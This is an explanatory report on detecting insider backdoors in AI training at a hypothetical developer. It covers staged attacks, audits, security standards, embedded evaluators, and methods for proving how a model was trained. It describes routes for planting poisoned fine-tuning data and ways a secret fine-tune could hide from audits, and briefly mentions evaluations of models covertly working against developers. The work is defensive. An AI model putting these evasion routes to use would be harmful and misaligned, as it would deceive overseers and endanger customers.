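
| What the tester tried | Blocked | Noticed | Time to notice | Traced to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding examples after the data was frozen | Yes | Yes | 10 minutes | Yes |
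| Approving her own change through an AI agent's account | Yes | No | Never | No |
| Labelling the examples as a supplier's work | No | Yes | 6 days | No |
| Asking a busy colleague to approve without reading | No | No | Never | No |

In the second attempt, the software blocked the change but nobody investigated, so a real insider could have tried something else the next day. In the third, the security team suspected an innocent labeller at the supplier. Whether six days is fast enough depends on when training starts. If the run begins that evening, the team finds out only after the model has trained on the examples.

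The test also has to be safe. The tester has written authorization stating what she may do and until when. The controller gives the training service a list of the marked examples' hashes, and the service removes anything on the list just before training, so the examples are kept out even if every other control has failed. A second person must sign the list, since someone who controlled it could use it to delete real data. The controller stops the test if a real incident occurs or if the company is about to discipline the wrong person. Afterwards, Pellworth closes the account and checks that none of the examples remain.

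This shows whether the change would have reached the run, but Pellworth can train a copy to find out what it would have done to the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend staging attacks on the training process on isolated machines, with replica pipelines and representative checkpoints, because an attack on a real run could corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars of computation. They acknowledge that this makes the attacks somewhat less realistic and are not confident that they remain realistic enough.

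### What 30 caught attempts would show

Suppose Pellworth stages 30 attempts and catches them all. If its controls miss a share p of such attempts, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Pellworth can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 9.5% of such attempts, because with a higher miss rate, a perfect score would occur less than one time in twenty. This is a much weaker claim than "we caught everything" suggests. A single miss would raise the limit to about 15%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 attempts without a miss. That is nearly six a week for a year, often enough that the staff would come to expect them.

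The limit also applies only to attacks like those the tester tried. If she made ten attempts by each of three routes, the upper limit on the miss rate for any single route is about 26%. The limit doesn't cover routes she never thought of, and a tester who arrived two weeks ago will think of fewer routes than an engineer who has worked there for six years. Pellworth could narrow that gap by asking its own engineers, in confidence, how they would get round the controls.

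The security team could catch every attempt by questioning every change, so the controller should also count the ordinary changes the team stopped during the test. The attempts the team misses are often more useful than the overall score. Because the busy colleague approved a change without reading it, Pellworth knows what to fix, and the tester can repeat that attempt afterward.

### Exercises led by governments

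A company that stages its own attacks chooses the tester, the targets and what to publish. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose that the US government fund regular attack exercises at frontier developers. Because few teams are expert at both breaking into networks and corrupting models, Banerjee and Aarne would divide the work. Intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development pipelines. Specialist firms would start with some access and try to sabotage or subvert a model.

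The specialists' part is closer to an insider attack, because an insider does not need to break in. In the first rounds, the specialists would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would gradually remove these advantages to find out how much protection a company needs to detect and block an attack. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test poisoning during pre-training, since later training might remove its effect.

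The programme would begin with one or two volunteer developers and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or designated as critical infrastructure. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the companies. Classification would keep the weaknesses from attackers, but customers might learn only that an exercise had taken place.

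One precedent for staged attacks is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 Defense Department exercise. A National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. The exercise is good evidence that a staged attack can force an institution to act, but weaker evidence about insiders, because the team was simulating an attack from outside.

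### What an auditor does

A staged attack tests a few chosen changes, while an auditor looks at everyday work over a longer period, perhaps January to June. She starts with Pellworth's written rules, such as the requirement that two people approve every released model, and then looks for evidence that staff followed them.

The auditor takes the list of models that ran during the months under audit from the serving machines and traces each one to its release document, signatures and training records. If she started from the approvals instead, she might match every approval to a model and still miss a model that was never approved.

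Pellworth also made about 6,000 smaller changes to data and code, too many to check one by one, so the auditor draws 60 at random. For each, she checks who wrote it, who approved it, and whether the approver had the right to approve it that day. She also checks how long the approval took, because someone who approved 4,000 lines of code after 20 seconds can't have reviewed them, even if the signature is genuine.

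If all 60 are in order, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 4.9% on the share of faulty approvals. That could still mean nearly 300 changes, and one could be enough for a backdoor. She should therefore sample only routine changes, and check every release, emergency override and change to who holds sensitive permissions.

For each override, the auditor checks the stated reason against the record of outages. She also finds out how long the override lasted and whether anyone reviewed the change afterwards. A run of brief overrides by one administrator, none during an outage, would need an explanation.

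Interviews can reveal things that aren't in the logs. The auditor speaks to reviewers separately and asks each to describe the last change they refused. If nobody can remember refusing one, the review may be a formality. She also asks what happens when a senior manager writes the change. Finally, she has an infrastructure engineer try to replace a checkpoint while she watches.

An auditor may give an opinion on a control's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone followed it, or on its operation, meaning whether it actually worked throughout a stated period. Pellworth could introduce a sound rule and get a favourable opinion on its design within a week, but an opinion on its operation would require months of records.

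A control can also be badly designed even when people follow it exactly. When the chief executive had 300 examples added before a release, two researchers approved them as the rule required, but both ultimately worked for her. A customer reading an audit report should therefore look for opinions on both the design and the operation of the controls, the dates those opinions cover and any systems the auditor left out.

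An audit opinion on a past period also goes out of date quickly at a company that changes its models every week. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from NIST, point out that traditional audits rely on snapshots. They say operators need automatic logs wherever anyone handles data, and a record that traces the data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Pellworth's records can show which data a training run used, but working out how one example affected the weights is much harder.

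### What the auditor can measure against

Pellworth could pass an audit against its own rules if those rules were weak, so the auditor also needs an outside standard. The best-known is RAND's scale of five levels of security against theft. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, explains that RAND developed the scale by mapping 38 ways to attack a developer and estimating how feasible each was.

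The levels, SL1 to SL5, rise with the strength of the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe SL3 as meant to protect against attackers with about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. SL4 is for operations with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and SL5 is for those with 1,000 people, several years and close to $1 billion. But budget is a poor measure of the threat from an insider. The employee who targeted the dairy spent nothing, because Pellworth had given her the access she needed.

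Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to add protection against tampering to these three levels, starting with SL3, where the threats covered would include disgruntled employees. The standards would be voluntary and would cover the origin of data, approval by several people and monitoring of insiders. They prefer one combined standard to a separate one for integrity, so that companies do not have to follow competing sets of rules.

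The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues already covers tampering, and it treats poisoned data as malicious code. Companies would keep outside data in a separate area until it passed automatic screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. They would also record which detector version screened each item, so they could rescreen old data when detectors improve. Only tested and signed code could run with direct access to the protected weights.

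Even so, bad examples that an employee writes on the internal network might never be screened, because the draft requires screening for data arriving from outside. Thiergart and colleagues also say that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

The current draft would be hard to audit against. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and hardware, and adds them to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It contains nothing from that catalogue's sections on audit and assessment, although later versions are meant to be more complete. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests developing such standards further, with comprehensive requirements for staff.

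In NIST's draft SP 800-239, released in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson name data poisoning as a major threat and warn that attackers could use flaws in shared computing systems to manipulate weights. But they cover only the computing environment and leave staff and suppliers to related work.

| Yardstick | Tampering | Main gap for insider backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL1 to SL5 (2024) | Built around theft and misuse of weights | No levels for the integrity of data and code |
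| SL5 draft (March 2026) | Covers weights, data and code | Incomplete, with no audit controls yet |
| NIST's SP 800-239 draft (July 2026) | Names poisoned data and altered weights | Leaves out staff and suppliers |

None of these standards is sufficient on its own. Pellworth's auditor could use SLSA's levels for code, the SL5 draft for approvals and outside data, and the company's own rules for graders and fine-tuning examples. She should state in her report which standard she used for each asset, because "meets SL3" would otherwise seem to cover tampering.

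### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit's result. Unlike RAND's levels, which describe the strength of a company's defences, an AAL describes the strength of the audit, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is poor.

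| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What may escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system from outside and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, samples of logs and data, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
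| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Highly sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit supports little more than an opinion on whether insider controls are well designed, because the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. An opinion on whether the controls operate as designed requires at least AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, and they call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

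They also warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. An auditor might approve the controls on Pellworth's public coding model while an internal model with weaker controls writes the training data for its successor. Pellworth might also protect its customer service well but leave its training machines exposed. Each conclusion should therefore state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. If Pellworth let authors choose their own reviewers again, last month's favourable opinion should no longer count.

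At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her. Even if Pellworth's management is honest, a dishonest administrator could prepare the logs she samples. She should collect sensitive records directly from the system, or request them from two people who do not work together.

The work also requires two kinds of expertise, because a firm that tests ordinary networks may not recognise a poisoned data set, and a model specialist may not know how to examine an access system. Brundage and colleagues would allow subcontractors but make one lead auditor responsible for any gaps between their work.

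### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

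Anthropic is also developing two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A customer should ask which level an evaluator had, since "independently evaluated" could describe any of the three levels.

An auditor of insider controls mainly needs to check permissions, read logs and interview staff, so not seeing the architecture matters little. METR may publish findings on the company's practices, so it could examine these controls.

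OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

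Those materials would help find tampering, but the first assessments have another purpose. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. None of the four claims they will test is about an employee altering a model.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Such a rule would weaken an audit of insider controls, because a reviewer's account of pressure from a manager may be the only evidence.

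### Independence and the freedom to talk

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with independent evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The company admits the parallel is imperfect. Regulators send examiners to a bank, whereas an AI company chooses its own evaluators and can decide not to invite them back.

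Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

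Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company. They also say payment should not depend on the findings. They think these rules are not enough, because an auditor may soften a report in the hope of future work, so they want research into ways of paying auditors that do not rely on the company under audit. They also propose a body to accredit auditors and inspect their work, like the one that oversees American financial auditors.

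Employees also have to feel free to speak to auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a dispute like this may make other staff more cautious. Pellworth could make it easier for employees to speak by stating in writing what they may tell an auditor and letting them talk without a manager present.

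### Leaks and copies held outside

Outside evaluators with broad access are also a security risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says AI companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion include having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. An observer might prevent a leak but would also discourage frank interviews. The most important precaution against backdoors is to give auditors read-only access and log what they open.

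Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises or in a protected computing environment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models not in commercial use.

An auditor could also keep copies of the weights and training data, so that the developer could not replace or delete them after a complaint. The auditor would then need security as strong as the developer's.

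Pellworth could begin by storing its fine-tuning data with an outside custodian, since a set of 100,000 examples fits on a memory stick. The copy could be encrypted, with the key split so that Pellworth and the auditor must both agree to open it. In case Pellworth refuses, a court or regulator could hold a spare part of the key. For the much larger pre-training data and the weights, the custodian could keep only hashes.

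Pellworth has to deposit each set when freezing it, before anyone has a reason to alter it. The deposit proves only what Pellworth handed over, so the auditor still has to check that the training run used the same files.

### When management deceives its auditor

Dishonest managers can withhold systems, alter records or coach staff before interviews. Brundage and colleagues say that audits at the two lower levels may find mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud. They recommend randomly sampling logs, comparing public and private documents, and protecting and rewarding employees who report deception. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

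The auditor can also make deception harder by choosing her sample only after the custodian has received the log's latest hash. Management would then have to falsify the right entries before knowing which ones she would ask for. Surprise visits help for the same reason.

An auditor can look for hidden models by comparing the computing time a company had available with the time its recorded work used. If Pellworth has 1,000 chips, it has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. A secret pre-training run would leave a large gap between the two totals. But a short fine-tune on a few hundred poisoned examples might use 64 chips for an hour, less than 0.01% of the total, and failed jobs and idle machines would easily hide it.

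## Technical proof of how a model was trained

A secret fine-tune that used 64 chips for an hour would barely affect Pellworth's computing totals, but it would change the weights. An outsider could expose it by checking whether the data and code Pellworth declared produce the model it released. Pellworth's own signed records aren't enough for this check if management is dishonest. The outsider has to repeat some of the training, check a mathematical proof of it, or rely on hardware that Pellworth can't manipulate.

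In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues reviewed methods for proving how a model was trained and found none robust and practical enough for frontier models. Some already work for smaller models and short stages of training.

### Why the same inputs can give different weights

The simplest check is to run the training again. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer put the data, starting weights and training method into a hash tree and sign the root. A verifier confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. This works only if the same inputs always give the same weights, and for large models they usually don't.

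Rounding is the main reason the same training can give different results on different types of chip. Suppose a chip keeps three digits of every number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds the small numbers one at a time, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of sums, and different types of chip add the numbers in different orders.

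*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic run gives the same result every time on the same machine, and most training software has a setting for this. A reproducible run gives exactly the same result on different kinds of machine, which is much harder, partly because chips differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero and in the random numbers they generate from the same seed.

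Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences build up. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software, data order and seed, and the weights still diverged. An auditor who repeats a run on her own machines therefore has to decide how much difference to accept as consistent with honest training.

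### Proof-of-learning and its weakness

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which lets a verifier check how a model was trained without repeating the whole run. The developer keeps a transcript containing the settings, a series of checkpoints, and a list of the data used between them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a verifier would use this transcript. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the listed data, and rejects the proof if the result is too far from the next checkpoint.

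The method's weak point is that the verifier has to accept small mismatches caused by hardware differences. Researchers have shown that false transcripts can pass. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the method does not give sufficient guarantees.

Proof-of-learning was also meant for a different dispute, where a developer has to prove it owns a model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that the method only has to resist people with less computing power than the original training took. A developer that lies about its own model has at least as much computing power as the training took.

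The transcripts are also large. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would take 2.78 gigabytes per training step. Developers may also refuse to hand over their data and weights, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes. Encrypting the transcript doesn't hide them from the verifier, who has to decrypt it to repeat the training.

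### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer must convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced the weights, and the check must work even if the developer has plenty of computing power for cheating. Their procedure has five steps.

1. The developer hashes its dataset and uses the result to compute a seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
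2. It trains as usual, saves checkpoints, and gives the verifier the full transcript.
3. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms the starting weights and the order.
4. She tests whether each checkpoint looks as if it has just trained on the data listed for it.
5. She repeats the training for any segment that looks suspicious.

The seed is

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments. Changing one letter of one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order. This makes it very hard for a developer to train on one dataset and later invent another that fits the same checkpoints. It should also hinder an insider who wants to plant a backdoor by doctoring the random starting weights, since a public formula now produces them.

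The fourth step relies on a quirk of training. For a while, a model predicts text it has just seen slightly better than similar text it has not. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = (average error on held-out text) − (error on example d)

for the weights W at a given checkpoint. M normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d. If the developer made up a checkpoint or took it from another run, the peak is missing.

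Choi and colleagues tried their new tests mainly on a model with 124 million weights, and also on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion. The tests require 1.3% as much computation as the original training if the verifier samples 1% of the data, and repeating any segments of the training takes more. The tests detected spliced runs, invented checkpoints and training on less data than the developer claimed.

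These checks are much worse at finding extra data. The verifier can't test for examples she doesn't know about, so she has to find them by rerunning segments of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch small additions and so can't spot inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The verifier would learn what most of Pellworth's data was, but would probably miss 250 poisoned documents.

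### How much a spot-check can find

Suppose Pellworth divides its pre-training into 1,000 segments and someone has altered five of them. An auditor repeats 50 segments chosen at random. Each altered segment has a 95% chance of escaping her sample, so the chance that all five escape is about

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%,

and she finds an alteration only about 23% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding one, she has to repeat n segments, where

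(1 − n/1000)⁵ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 450.

That costs nearly half as much as the original training. If someone altered only one segment, she would have to repeat 950.

Random checks work much better against widespread deception. If Pellworth had used undeclared data in half the segments, repeating five would expose it about 97% of the time. But someone planting a backdoor doesn't need to alter that many. A typical step in the training run that Donaghy and colleagues describe reads about 4.7 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments total about 420,000 tokens, so they would fit in a single step out of nearly 81,000. Putting them all in one step might make the poisoning less effective, but an auditor can't count on that.

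These figures also assume that the auditor recognises an altered segment when she repeats it. If her result always differs slightly from the developer's, the effect of a few poisoned documents may be too small to distinguish from that usual difference.

### Training runs that repeat exactly

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get the same training results on two kinds of chip. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds each intermediate result. This removes most differences, but sometimes a result falls very close to the point where rounding switches from down to up. One chip might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. In such cases, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

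The auditor then repeats the whole training run and compares her checkpoint hashes with the developer's. If the final hashes differ, she and the developer use a binary search to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge can then find out who is wrong by repeating only the short stretch of training that leads to that checkpoint. A developer that refuses to supply a hash fails the audit.

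With the method developed by Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor's repeat of the training exactly matched the developer's for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. For the language model, the rounding record took up about 18 megabytes per step. An outsider has to trust that at least one auditor is honest. Srivastava and colleagues had not yet adapted the method to training spread over many machines.

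Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn spread training over many machines. Their software makes every chip add numbers in one fixed order and follow the same rounding rules. It also keeps the data in the same order however many machines take part. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 chips, hashed its state at every step, and published the data, the training code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat any step on a single machine by doing the work of the 48 chips one after another, then check that the hash matches exactly.

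One such chip would need more than three and a half years to repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Outsiders then have to trust that honest people have checked every step, since the poison could be in one that nobody repeated. Outsiders also depend on Gensyn's software library, which the company describes as proprietary.

With this method, training ran at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary optimised software on the same machines, and hashing every step slowed it further. Partly for this reason, the model trained on a tenth as much data as a comparable open model and did worse on most tests. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only pre-training.

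*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system with much lower overhead. At every step, the system records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and it signs the records as a chain. It also repeats randomly chosen steps during training. A verifier can check the chain without repeating the run, and can ask whether the developer used a particular document. With a model of 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

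The low overhead comes with a stronger assumption. The program that signs the records runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. That may be reasonable for a researcher without administrative access, but it is less reasonable for a company that owns the machines and wants to cheat. And if the system repeats only one step in a hundred, a single poisoned step that leaves the chain intact will still usually go undetected.

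### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and final weights, and express the training as a long series of equations. It would then compute a proof that inputs matching those hashes satisfy the equations. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the data or the weights, and would have to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof.

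*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later ask the developer to evaluate a chosen function on the data and weights, which might be used to count the training examples that contain the dairy's name. ZkAudit would suit a closed company like Pellworth better than any method that requires it to hand over a transcript.

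However, these proofs take far too long to compute. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with only 10 million weights. Their own method took six seconds for the same task. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that needs just under a second per step for a model of that size. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 70 billion weights would take nearly two hours per step, or about 22 years for 100,000 steps. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but would still have to pay for all the computation. Zingg and colleagues consider these proofs too expensive to be practical.

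### Training attested by hardware

In attested training, the developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the code loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training code adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. A user who receives the resulting report traces its signatures back to the manufacturer, then compares its hashes with the published code, data and weights. The developer can't change the code or data without invalidating the report (Zingg et al.).

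The user now has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody can break into the protected area. People with physical access have defeated some protected hardware, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one chip destroys the guarantee for everyone. Physical attacks matter most if the company is dishonest, because it can usually reach its own machines. Pellworth could reduce this risk by training in a data centre run by an independent firm.

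So far, researchers have shown attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning. It slows training somewhat, and until recently protected environments did not cover the graphics chips that do most of the computation. NVIDIA's newer chips support them, so Zingg and colleagues think the size limit may soon disappear.

A simpler version uses trusted platform modules, security chips found in most servers. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the company Mithril Security. The module records hashes of the machine's software as it starts, then ties the fine-tuning code and data to the resulting weights. Aguirre and Millet claim that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. This goes too far, because they also acknowledge that the project does not yet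 detect poisoned data and that nobody outside it had audited it.

The table leaves out proof-of-learning, because false transcripts can pass it.

| Method | What an outsider must trust | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Statistical tests, and a verifier who sees everything | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus repeated segments |
| Recorded rounding | At least one honest auditor | 117 million | 20–40% more time, plus a full repeat by the auditor |
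| Fixed-order arithmetic | The software, and honest checks of every step | 1.61 billion | About five times as slow |
| Training witnesses | A signing program the developer can't forge | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the checking software | 10 million, in the timings above | From just under a second to 22 minutes per step |
| Attested training | The chip maker and the hardware | Small models and fine-tuning | Some loss of speed |

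### Repeating post-training in full

The limits of spot-checks and the slowness of exact arithmetic matter much less in post-training, where an insider has most to gain. Suppose Pellworth fine-tunes its model on 100,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each. That is 100 million tokens, compared with the 1.4 trillion it used in pre-training, so repeating the fine-tuning takes about 1/14,000 as much computation. Even if exact arithmetic made the repeat run five times as slow, an auditor could check every step instead of a sample.

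She could also avoid most of the hardware problem by using the same type of machine as Pellworth, with the software set to be deterministic. She would load the parent checkpoint, the approved data and the approved settings, run the training, and compare the final hash with Pellworth's. A mismatch would expose a secret extra fine-tune, a swapped checkpoint or an unapproved setting. It would also expose an engineer who changed the weights in memory during the run, which Pellworth's own records could miss. Before concluding that anyone had tampered with the run, she would have to rule out innocent causes, such as a different software version.

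Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training text. If one random choice differs, the text changes, then the score, and then the weights. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a reinforcement-learning run on a model with 1.7 billion weights, where the software that generated the text and the software that trained the model produced identical numbers. This removes one source of variation. Pellworth would also have to save the random seeds, the graders, and any answers the model received from outside tools. Repeating a long run in full may cost too much.

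An auditor who repeats a fine-tune has to take the parent checkpoint as given. If that checkpoint contains a backdoor from pre-training, an honest fine-tune may leave the backdoor in place, and her repeat will still match the original perfectly.

### A faithful record can describe poisoned training

Like Pellworth's own signatures, these methods show which data and code produced the weights, but not whether the data was clean. The employee who targeted the dairy put her examples into the approved set, so an auditor who repeated the fine-tune would produce the same backdoor and the same hash. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning, calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

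Donaghy and colleagues say their method can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. This is an advance against a company that hides part of its training set, or an engineer who adds data after approval. The check itself would not catch someone who put poisoned data in the declared training set.

But a proof does stop the insider from hiding poisoned data where nobody else will ever see it. She has to put it in the declared training set, where a better scanner may find it two years later. Neither she nor Pellworth could then claim that the model learned from something else.

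Zingg and colleagues also suggest that the developer publish a hash of its whole data collection, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which documents the model trains on and in what order. If the model trained on one document in ten, an attacker who needs 250 of their documents in the training run would have to plant about 2,500, which would be easier to notice. Nobody yet knows how well this works or how much it would reduce the model's performance. It also seems better suited to pre-training than to training on a small set of carefully chosen examples.

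### Would publishing everything help?

A developer could publish its weights, data and training code so that outsiders can judge how the model was trained. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this would achieve much at present, since outsiders can't confirm that the developer really used the published data, or easily find poisoned examples in it. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, whose contents may have changed since training. Others include text generated by closed models, whose training outsiders can't inspect.

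Publication might still deter a dishonest developer, since it adds some risk of discovery. Zingg and colleagues are not convinced, because a small risk may not deter anyone and customers may feel safer than they should.

Openness has drawbacks besides helping attackers get poisoned data past the filters. Anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Publishing training data also makes it easier for copyright holders to prove that a developer used their work, so some companies now release less of it.

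The case for openness is strongest for the training code, because it is ordinary software that reviewers can read, including the part that selects and orders the data. Researchers have also learned much of what they know about weaknesses in language models by studying published weights. A training run like the one by Donaghy and colleagues addresses the first objection, because outsiders can confirm that the published data produced the model. Zingg and colleagues themselves expect open data to become much more valuable if attested training becomes practical for frontier models.

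Another advantage of having many readers is that each possible target has a reason to search for its own name. Pellworth's reviewers had no reason to search 100,000 examples for one customer's name, but the dairy could search for its own in a minute. Many readers are therefore more useful against a narrow backdoor than against a general one. The search would fail if the trigger were a kind of situation, or if the poisoned examples did not contain the name.

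Pellworth could get part of this benefit without publishing anything. An auditor could hold the fine-tuning data and search it for names that customers submit. She would have to repeat the fine-tune to confirm that this was the data Pellworth had used. Zingg and colleagues also consider partial openness worth exploring, including confidential access for a government or an outside auditor.

### Proof that customers get the model that was checked

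Suppose an auditor has confirmed every stage of Pellworth's training. The dairy still uses the model through Pellworth's servers, and Aguirre and Millet warn that a company could have one model certified and then deploy another. If Pellworth published the weights, the dairy could run the model on its own machines and check that the hash matches the certified model's. Otherwise, the dairy needs evidence of which model the servers are running.

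Comparing the model's answers with those of the checked version might reveal a complete replacement, but it would probably miss a second model that Pellworth's servers used only for the dairy's requests.

Protected hardware can give better evidence. A trusted execution environment would load the model, hash the weights and sign a statement of the hash. The dairy's software would verify the statement before sending any code. The statement should also cover the serving software and the system prompt. The dairy would again have to trust the chip maker and the hardware.

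Another approach makes a model's answers repeatable. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* describes software that issues a receipt with each answer, tying it to the model, the prompt and the settings. Anyone with the same model can run the request again on supported hardware and should get exactly the same text. This is the vendor's own description. Since Pellworth's weights are secret, the dairy would have to give its receipt to an auditor with access to them.

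Whether checks can catch a developer giving one customer a different model depends on who chooses the answers to check. Suppose Pellworth handles a million requests a day, 20 of them from the dairy, and the auditor repeats 1,000 at random. Her sample has about a 2% chance of including any of the dairy's requests. But if the dairy can choose some of its own receipts for checking after it has received the answers, Pellworth can't give it a different model without a serious risk of discovery.

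Finally, the auditor has to connect the model named in the receipt to the one whose training she checked. If Pellworth serves a quantised version, she can repeat the conversion and confirm that it produces the file on the servers. The conversion takes far less computation than training.
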